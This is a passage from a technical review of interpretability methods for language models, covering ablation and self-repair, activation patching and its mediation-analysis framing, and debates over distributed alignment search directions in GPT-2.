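Ablation can also understate a component's role, because other components may take over. Wang and colleagues (2022) found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small that did this when they ablated the heads that normally copy the right name. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the total fall in that logit after resample ablation. They expected the total to be at least as large, since ablation might also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

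In one example from McGrath and colleagues, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, also reduced it less. For ablations at middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues found this surprising because it protects the model from a kind of damage that never occurs in ordinary use.

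*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces part of the apparent repair to LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the network computes its logits. This rescaling can hide some of an ablation's effect without any other component compensating for the ablated one. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, so removing it should leave 9.5. If the removal also shrinks the stream so that LayerNorm scales everything else up by 2%, the logit is 9.69 and the head appears to contribute only 0.31.

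On the tokens where one head in the small model Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, zero ablation shrank the residual stream every time, mean ablation did so on 98.75% of tokens, and resampling did so on 90.66%. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they consider this rough. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value.

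Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the remainder also involves no switch to a backup. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true or false. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two prompts, and let Δ be its value on the other prompt minus its value on the current one. Replacing the neuron's value with v then gives a "dose" of

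λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

Dose is measured on a scale where the original value is +1, the other prompt's value is −1, and their midpoint is 0. If a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, replacing the 6 with zero gives a dose of −2, well past the false statement's value. Replacing it with a dataset average of 4.5 gives 0.25. For a pair with values of 4.2 and 3.8, the same average gives 2.5 and zero gives −20. The dose from a single ablation method therefore varies from pair to pair without the researcher choosing it.

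Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later neurons and other directions responded. Between doses of −1 and +1, a direction's contribution to the answer was roughly a straight line,

contribution = baseline + γλ.

If γ is negative, the direction already counteracts the neuron before ablation. With a baseline of 1 and a γ of −3, the direction contributes −2 normally and +1 at a dose of zero. Its coefficient is the same in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on.

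Across four language models, 68 of the 81 directions tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well. On the IOI task, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

This is good evidence that some self-repair is only apparent, but it doesn't cover every case. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single true-or-false task in the four larger models, chose the directions by the words they promote or suppress, and found that the straight line fails at larger doses. They also say their results don't rule out a component that is normally inactive and switches on only after an ablation. Their range from −1 to +1 also doesn't test for natural support. For the pair at 4.2 and 3.8, a value of 4.5 lies outside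 the range even if many other prompts produce it.

If a component that normally counteracts the ablated one weakens in response, the small total effect correctly describes how the network responds to changes in the ablated component's output. But if the ablation activates a backup that is normally dormant, the result partly describes a network state that ordinary prompts never produce. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by comparing a component's effect before and after the primary components are removed, because a component with a large effect afterwards might have had it all along.

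### Comparing a head with other heads

A drop in performance also means little if ablating almost any head would cause it. Huang (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, using a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth.

The audit began with an error in existing code for zeroing a head. A transformer computes each head separately, joins the results and passes them through a matrix that mixes them. The existing code cleared a slice of the output after the mixing, which removed part of every head's contribution. Huang instead cleared the head's own slice before the mixing. The two versions' estimates of the heads' effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

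Huang also measured the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. The model scored 99.5% on copying, so a head could matter without changing many answers. It scored 0% on a comparison task in arithmetic, so accuracy could not fall any further.

Huang then used half of the copying examples to choose the five heads that did the most damage when zeroed, and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets matched by layer. No set of either kind had an average drop as large as that of the chosen five.

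The evidence that these heads specialise in copying was weaker. Their effect was larger on copying than on arithmetic, but 7.8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference, and 27.4% did in a larger run. On a second model, DistilGPT2, the evidence for specialisation was strong.

Matched heads control for general fragility, but not for the size of the change. Zeroing a head with a large average output makes a larger change, so that head is more likely to rank among the most damaging. Huang acknowledges that zeroing puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, but did not repeat the test with mean or resample ablation. Comparing each ablation with other changes of the same size, as *Size-Matched Nulls* does, would help separate the effect of losing what the head computes from the effect of the size of the change.

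If researchers search repeatedly for the best set of components, the search needs a control too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reruns the whole search under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each prompt pair are interchangeable, to show how good a set the search would find by chance.

### Matching the replacement to the claim

Unnatural replacement values usually hurt performance, and whether this weakens or strengthens a conclusion depends on the claim. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses this point to defend mean ablation for testing circuits. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit to see whether it still performs well, the unnatural values probably make the test harder to pass. But when the evidence for a component's importance is a drop in performance after ablation, any damage caused by the replacement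 value also counts as evidence for the claim. It is therefore sensible to choose a replacement whose side effects would make the claim harder to support.

| Claim | Replacement to use | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This edit changes the output (effect) | Any | The exact value and the point in the computation where it goes in |
| We can remove this component in practice (control) | The value that the deployed model will use, often zero | Tests under the conditions of use |
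| The network uses this component's information (natural mechanism) | Optimal, then resample or a matched prompt | Comparison with matched heads on new data, and a check that the result does not depend on an unnatural constant |
| The network does not need this component (natural mechanism) | Resample | The component's direct effect, in case later components compensate |
| This circuit is enough to do the task (natural mechanism) | Resample or mean, with optimal as the best case | Agreement with the model's errors as well as its correct answers |
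| Some prompt would switch this component off (prompt) | None | The prompt itself |

Agreement between methods is most persuasive when the network does something coherent after the ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples add one to every sum, a pattern that the model learns to continue. When the researchers ablated a set of heads, the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time, whether they used zeros, averages or values from matched prompts with ordinary sums. General damage would be unlikely to produce correct arithmetic under all three methods.

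## Choosing prompt pairs when one component is patched

A value copied from another prompt is natural by itself, but it may form an unnatural combination with the rest of the network. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states at a site fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but a patch that takes one coordinate from each can produce (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a state outside the natural set, unless that set is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

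Such combinations are also hard to detect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models that kept every neuron within its natural range. None of the detectors they tried found these pathways reliably.

### Four runs, two of them hybrids

A patching experiment uses a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which differs in some chosen respect. The component's value can come from either prompt, and so can its bypass, meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier information past it. There are therefore four possible runs, shown here with invented logit differences:

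| | Component's value from the clean prompt | Component's value from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the network on the clean prompt | 4 | 1.5 |
| Rest of the network on the corrupted prompt | 1 | 0 |

Only the runs that give 4 and 0 come from real prompts. The other two are hybrids, and every estimate of the component's effect uses at least one of them.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines two such effects. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted one, and M(a) the component's value on prompt a. Y(a) is the output on prompt a, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on a when the component's value is set to M(a′).

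- The natural indirect effect is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.
- The pure indirect effect is Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = 1 − 0 = 1.
- The interaction is the natural effect minus the pure one, 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Here its effect is 2.5 when the rest of the network is clean and 1 when the rest is corrupted. The names can cause confusion because Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect corresponds to what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

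These quantities come from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give the example of knee replacement, which may improve quality of life partly by helping patients walk faster. To separate that part, a researcher needs to know what patients' quality of life would be if they had the surgery but walked at the speed they would have had without it. Nobody can observe this, and even checking the usual assumption about such outcomes would require a trial in which the same people go through both conditions without any carryover from the first. An interpretability researcher, however, can run the model on both prompts and patch the component's activation from one run into the other.

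Being able to run the hybrid does not make it natural, however. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, state a positivity condition for the intermediate variable: every value that occurs under one treatment must have some chance of occurring under the other, among people with the same covariates. In symbols,

Pr(M = m | C, A = a) > 0 for every m that occurs when A = a′,

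where C stands for the covariates and A for the treatment. They warn, in discussing a closely related estimand, that this kind of condition may often fail and has received too little attention. In their invented example, patients who manage their psychiatric symptoms poorly score between 0 and 3 on effective use of medical care, while the full range is 0 to 5. The data then contain nothing about how a patient with poor symptom management and a score of 5 would fare.

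The condition has a fairly direct counterpart in neural networks, though neither epidemiology paper discusses them. The component should sometimes produce a value like the inserted one when the rest of the network is in a state like its current one. Producing that value on some other prompt is not enough if the rest of the network is in a different state there.

### Noising and denoising

Noising runs the clean prompt with the component's corrupted value and measures the natural indirect effect. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt with the component's clean value and measures the pure indirect effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

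The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B feed into C, and both are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one. The output is C's value, and the researcher patches only A.

| How C combines A and B | Clean run | Clean run, corrupted A | Corrupted run, clean A | Corrupted run | Natural effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
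| AND (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR (needs either) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who patches one component at a time will miss both inputs to the OR gate when noising and both inputs to the AND gate when denoising.

Denoising can also make a late component seem responsible for what earlier components computed. In a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, the network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects the head's copying of "Nobel".

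*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify connections between components. It labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and a sum if both do. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, the OR connections almost always came from components with the same function, while the AND connections usually came from components with different functions.

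These labels depend on the two searches returning similar numbers of connections. If noising returns many more, some sums will look like ANDs. Circuits from the combined search reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits from noising alone, but removing the combined-search circuits from the model did more damage, which suggests that they left out less of the mechanism.

### Why close prompt pairs shrink the interaction

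Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is at most

(change in the component's output) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature).

Both changes are distances between the clean and corrupted values. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the network's output changes as the residual stream changes, and its maximum is taken over the region between the four runs. If the later layers are linear in that region, the curvature is zero and there is no interaction, however far apart the prompts are.

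The four outputs in the first example fit the formula

Y = m + 1.5b + 1.5mb,

where m stands for the component and b for the bypass, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose a researcher chooses a closer corrupted prompt, on which m and b fall only to 0.5. The natural effect is then 1.25, the pure effect 0.875 and the interaction 0.375. Halving both distances has cut the interaction to a quarter of its original size. The natural effect was 2.5 times the pure one and is now about 1.4 times as large, so it matters less which of them the researcher reports.

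Close prompt pairs also limit how unnatural a hybrid can be. When the component writes to the residual stream, the noising hybrid differs from the clean run only by the change in the component's output, and from the corrupted run only by the change in the bypass. Its distance from the nearest natural state is therefore at most the smaller of these two changes. The same bound holds for the denoising hybrid. Even a small change can still push a neuron past the point at which it activates, but this is less likely when the distance is short.

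Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with the three-name prompts was 0.15.

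The comparison between the two GPT-2 Small figures for the IOI task is the most informative, because only the corrupted prompts differ. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may come from heads that hardly matter, whose order is close to arbitrary, but important heads also change rank substantially.

A patching method that works well on networks compiled with Tracr could still give misleading rankings in a trained language model. Tracr compiles a hand-written program into a transformer, so researchers already know the network's mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually just add.

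### Backup heads and the 26-head circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified 26 attention heads that account for most of GPT-2 Small's performance on the IOI task. Three of them, the name mover heads, copy the right name to the output, and another eight are backup heads that take over when researchers ablate these three. The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, as in "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name, which the model needs to do the task.

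With these prompts, each effect misses a different part of the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted the clean output of head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, into the corrupted run, the logit difference rose by 2.58, the largest pure effect of any head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest natural effect. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by natural effect.

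The pure effect misses heads that depend on the rest of the circuit. Head 5 in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name, has a natural effect of 1.08 but a pure effect of 0.02. The corrupted sentence contains no repeated name, so restoring this head alone has almost no effect.

To find out whether one head backs up another, a researcher has to ablate them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a negative interaction, which means that a head matters less when the rest of the network is working, is an unreliable sign of a backup. All four backup heads that behave like name movers have negative interactions, but three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Head 2 in layer 10 has an interaction of only −0.07, yet its natural effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated.

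Effects on groups of heads can be even less intuitive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of different groups in the clean run with their values from the three-name prompts:

| Heads replaced | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the circuit and the other 118 heads acted independently, replacing all 144 heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. Replacing them all actually lowers it by about 1.08 less than replacing the circuit alone, and the drop was also smaller on 860 of 1,000 individual prompt pairs. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name.

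One possible explanation is that patching only the circuit creates a hybrid state. The circuit's 26 heads carry information from one prompt, while the other 118 respond to a mixture of two. When a researcher replaces all 144, every head's output comes from the same prompt, so the larger intervention can leave the network in a more coherent state. The experiment did not measure how natural either state was, and the 118 heads may instead oppose the circuit even in unpatched runs, where the circuit outweighs them.

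### Is the interaction an error?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against treating the interaction as contamination and trying to remove it. They compare it to interactions that epidemiologists study for their own sake. In a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection in younger people and lower it in older ones, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

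In GPT-2 Small, the interactions similarly give clues about what heads do. The name movers have negative interactions. Heads that detect repeated names have positive interactions and pure effects near zero, because their output is useful only when other heads can act on it. The two negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, have positive interactions and negative pure effects. Neither effect alone separates these groups. Removing the interaction would also discard the evidence that the repetition detectors matter, and controlling for it fully would require testing combinations of heads, of which the pairs alone number 10,296 for 144 heads.

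This is a good argument for reporting the interaction, but interpreting it requires more care because two of its four terms come from hybrid runs. If the interaction is large, we can't tell from the four outputs whether the network combines two signals when it processes ordinary text, or whether the mismatch between the two prompts triggered something that ordinary text never triggers.

Some of the evidence favours the first reading. The interactions mostly have the same sign within the groups that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Wang and colleagues also used patching with similar prompts, however, so the two results are not fully independent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the activations of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted values, and the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. A dormant pathway that switched on at some threshold would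 more likely produce a sudden jump, but averaging over many prompts could smooth out jumps that occur at different points.

### What close pairs leave out

If a researcher chose the closest possible prompts, the interaction would be small and the hybrids would be near natural states, but the experiment would test a narrower claim, because patching can find only components whose values differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not ones that establish that the answer is a country, because both prompts call for a country.

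They list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and John then gives someone a bottle of milk:

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the right answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer and its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
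| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of the components that matter for the task |

In the first row, both sentences repeat a name in the same positions, so heads that detect the repetition should change little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that with swapped names, the natural-effect ranking would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repetition, out of the top 26. One of them, head 5 in layer 5, ranks second with the three-name prompts. A researcher who used only swapped names could correctly say which heads carry the name's identity, but would be wrong to conclude that the other heads play no part in the task.

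Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow pairs for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete. A researcher can also reach a distant prompt by changing one property at a time and patching between neighbouring prompts. Each step supports a claim about one property, and the hybrids stay closer to natural states. But the effects of the steps may not add up to the effect of changing everything at once, so a claim about the whole task still needs the distant pair. For that pair, the researcher should report all four outputs, because a single noising or denoising score doesn't show how much the result depends on the rest of the network.

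## Searching for a subspace that carries a variable

Patching a whole attention head or MLP layer replaces everything it outputs, even if only a small part of that output concerns the variable under study. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so patching individual neurons may not isolate it either. Researchers therefore look for a subspace, meaning one or more directions in activation space. An activation's coordinate along a direction is a weighted sum of its neurons' values.

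To complete the IOI sentences, for example, GPT-2 Small tracks whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. This variable has only two values, so a single direction could represent it.

### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. Grant and colleagues set out the method in roughly these steps:

1. **Hypothesis.** The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might use. For IOI, one variable records the position of the repeated name, and the algorithm answers with the name in the other position.
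2. **Rotation.** A learned matrix R turns the activation h into new coordinates, z = Rh. The first k coordinates are supposed to hold the variable, and the others hold everything else.
3. **Swap.** The network processes a base prompt and a source prompt. The researcher replaces the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, rotates back, and lets the network continue.
4. **Training.** The algorithm predicts the answer after the swap. If the base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the repeated name comes first in the source, the predicted answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Gradient descent adjusts R to make the predicted answer more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
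5. **Scoring.** Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new prompt pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer after the swap.

For a single direction v of length 1, the swap produces

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

The training loss is the negative log-probability of the predicted answer, with no term for where h′ lies. A swap along v changes the answer if the two prompts differ along v and later layers respond to v. Training rewards any direction that meets both conditions, even if it meets them for unrelated reasons.

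### A direction that joins two unrelated ones

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has three hidden units and outputs its own input. On input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit is called disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it varied. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

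The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. Suppose we patch along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The two states differ along v by 4/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base state.

| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
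| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 2·2 + 1 = 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum has the same effect as patching the whole state, for any pair of inputs. Patching from x′ into x gives the state ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. This direction and the third unit would score equally well under DAS, since both give the predicted answer every time.

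Grant and colleagues point out that a dormant direction doesn't vary across inputs, so any movement along it takes the network outside its natural support. Distance from the natural states would not by itself expose the problem. The natural states form the line (x, 0, x). The state (3, 2, 1) is about 2.4 from that line, closer than (1, 0, 5), which results from patching the correct unit and is about 2.8 away. The state (1, 0, 5) is unnatural only because its first unit has the wrong value for an input of 5, and the output ignores that unit. In (3, 2, 1), the entire change in output comes from the second unit, which is never active without intervention.

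### The same pattern in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small signal the position of the repeated name, and that the name mover heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on this MLP's neurons anyway, and on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token.

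They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one, as a percentage of the difference without a patch, which averages about 3.5. A reduction of 100% would give the two names equal logits. A negative figure means the patch made the model favour the right name more strongly.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Share of answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
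| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. About half of the learned MLP direction lay in these dimensions. Patching along that half alone had no effect, but removing it from the direction cut the patch's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The MLP's output normally hardly depends on the name's position, but it depended strongly on position after patching along the full direction.

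Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an illusion partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Such a direction seems to exist because of the layer's position in the network rather than anything it learned. They expect to find one in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they think it implausible that all these MLPs take part in the computation.

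They judged the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation. Its effect largely survives when the disconnected part, defined here as the part the name movers can't read, is removed. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. Everything that earlier layers compute at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there, as it can with a patch in the MLP. They recommend running DAS at such bottlenecks.

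They found similar MLP directions in GPT-2 XL that changed the answers to factual prompts. They also linked these directions to ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights. In layers 20 to 35, a patch along one direction closely approximates a ROME edit, and removing the disconnected part eliminates almost all of the patch's effect. This helps explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it.

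### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue first that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because the third unit of the toy network would fail it. The output responds only to the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

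That figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make it look worse. But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. The toy network has a single output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction does better than the third unit, keeping 40% of its effect compared with 20%. The test therefore can't identify the illusion in the toy network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader criticism even though the figure of 1.8 does not. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one, so different directions can leave different remainders.

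A second argument is that the toy network has more than one correct description. If we use (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 as axes in place of the first two units, the network computes

y = x − x + x.

The "illusory" direction now carries x, a second direction carries −x and cancels it, and the third unit carries another copy of x. Patching the first term gives x′ − x + x = x′. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels are arbitrary in the toy network, and that the layer-8 MLP could also contain two signals that cancel. They consider such cancellation in the MLP unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly, and because random weights produce the same result. They also admit that they have no definition of the true explanation to judge an illusion against.

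Wu and colleagues also argue, correctly, that natural activations vary in disconnected directions, so it is unsurprising that a learned direction includes some of them, as the third unit shows. A swap copies values that inputs can produce, but it can create a state that no input produces, such as (3, 2, 1) in the toy network. Their further claim that swaps operate by construction within the set of states that inputs can produce is therefore not always true of the state a swap creates.

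Their remaining objections concern the experiments:

- **The MLP direction rarely changed the answer.** GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the IOI prompts, but the swap produced the predicted answer on only 4.2%. They read this as a failure to find any structure, and say that their own studies routinely find much higher accuracies, such as about 85% in one model.
- **The logit difference can mislead.** If the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about half, yet the model's behaviour hardly changes.
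- **The factual directions probably don't generalise.** Makelov and colleagues trained each one on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer.

The objection about factual directions is strong, so the IOI result is the better evidence. But the logit-difference example describes that result poorly. A logit difference of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and reducing the difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. That is a large effect for one component, because several components share the position signal in this circuit.

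Wu and colleagues reran the search and found nearly the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. The two groups therefore agree that the MLP does not supply the position signal. Makelov and colleagues showed that a learned direction can still have a sizeable effect there, so such an effect does not establish a natural mechanism. Wu and colleagues showed that a disconnected part does not prove a direction wrong, and that a researcher who required high accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction. But high accuracy is not sufficient either, because the direction in the toy network has perfect accuracy.

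### When a part has more effect than the whole

Whole-state patching is activation patching applied to everything at a site, so it involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use it as the reference for learned directions. They show that if we split the change in activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the effects sum to the whole-state effect to first order, ignoring curvature in the later layers. Under this approximation, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

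In their two-dimensional example, switching from the base to the source prompt changes the activation by Δ = (1, 0), and the output has gradient w = (1, 1) with respect to the activation. Patching along a unit direction d changes the output by (d·Δ)(d·w).

| Patch | Effect when w = (1, 1) | Effect when w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 1 | 0 |
| Along Δ | 1 | 0 |
| Halfway between Δ and w | 1.207 | 0.5 |
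| Perpendicular to the halfway direction | −0.207 | −0.5 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect because it moves the activation along the second coordinate, which does not change when the prompt changes. When w = (0, 1), the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, as in the illusion. The learned edit is never longer than Δ, so it cannot be detected by its size.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, the loss in the fourth step, which keeps rewarding a larger effect until the predicted answer is almost certain. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models, at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. DAS had a larger effect than that in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3 times the whole-state effect. They then started from the same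 directions and changed only the objective, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of changing the prompt. This removed most of the excess, and the effect was typically within about 3% of the target.

At earlier layers in six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. On one movie review, for example, patching the whole state at a verb produced 9% of the effect of changing the prompt, while patching only the learned direction produced 86%. At 4,300 sites, most of them among those 16,489, DAS had a significant effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of the effects at these sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the prompt.

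Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Patching along a learned direction can make the last token attend more to the patched position, even where patching the whole state would not. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess across the 18,221 sites, but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching.

The choice of target also matters at these earlier sites. Training towards the full effect of changing the prompt still produced an excess, because most sites supply only part of that effect. Training towards the site's own whole-state effect mostly removed the excess.

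Control tasks weaken a common reason for preferring DAS, which is that it produces large effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by effect size, the median DAS score is two to three times that of whole-state patching. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS is no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes.

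Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned effect. If the learned effect is larger, they recommend not treating the excess as stronger evidence about the site. If the whole-state effect is not above zero, they would not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed.

The comparison would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2, whose effect was 46.7% against a reference of −8%. It is less useful for deciding whether a direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful also exceeds its reference, at 140.7% against 123.6%, while the illusory direction in the toy network matches its reference exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that the check measures only the size of an effect.

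Whole-state patching uses no training objective, but it can still violate overlap by creating an unnatural state. If other routes to the output still carry information from the base prompt, the result is a hybrid like those in single-component patching. In Pythia-410M, copying the whole state at two words of a sentence produced about 120% of the effect of changing the entire prompt.

### Searches without the linear restriction

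DAS uses a linear map to find its coordinates, but a variable might follow a curve in activation space. A more flexible map could find such a variable, but it could also create the match it is supposed to detect. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. Intuitively, a flexible enough map can then recover the input from its activation and itself compute the algorithm's variable. After the swap, it can output an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer.

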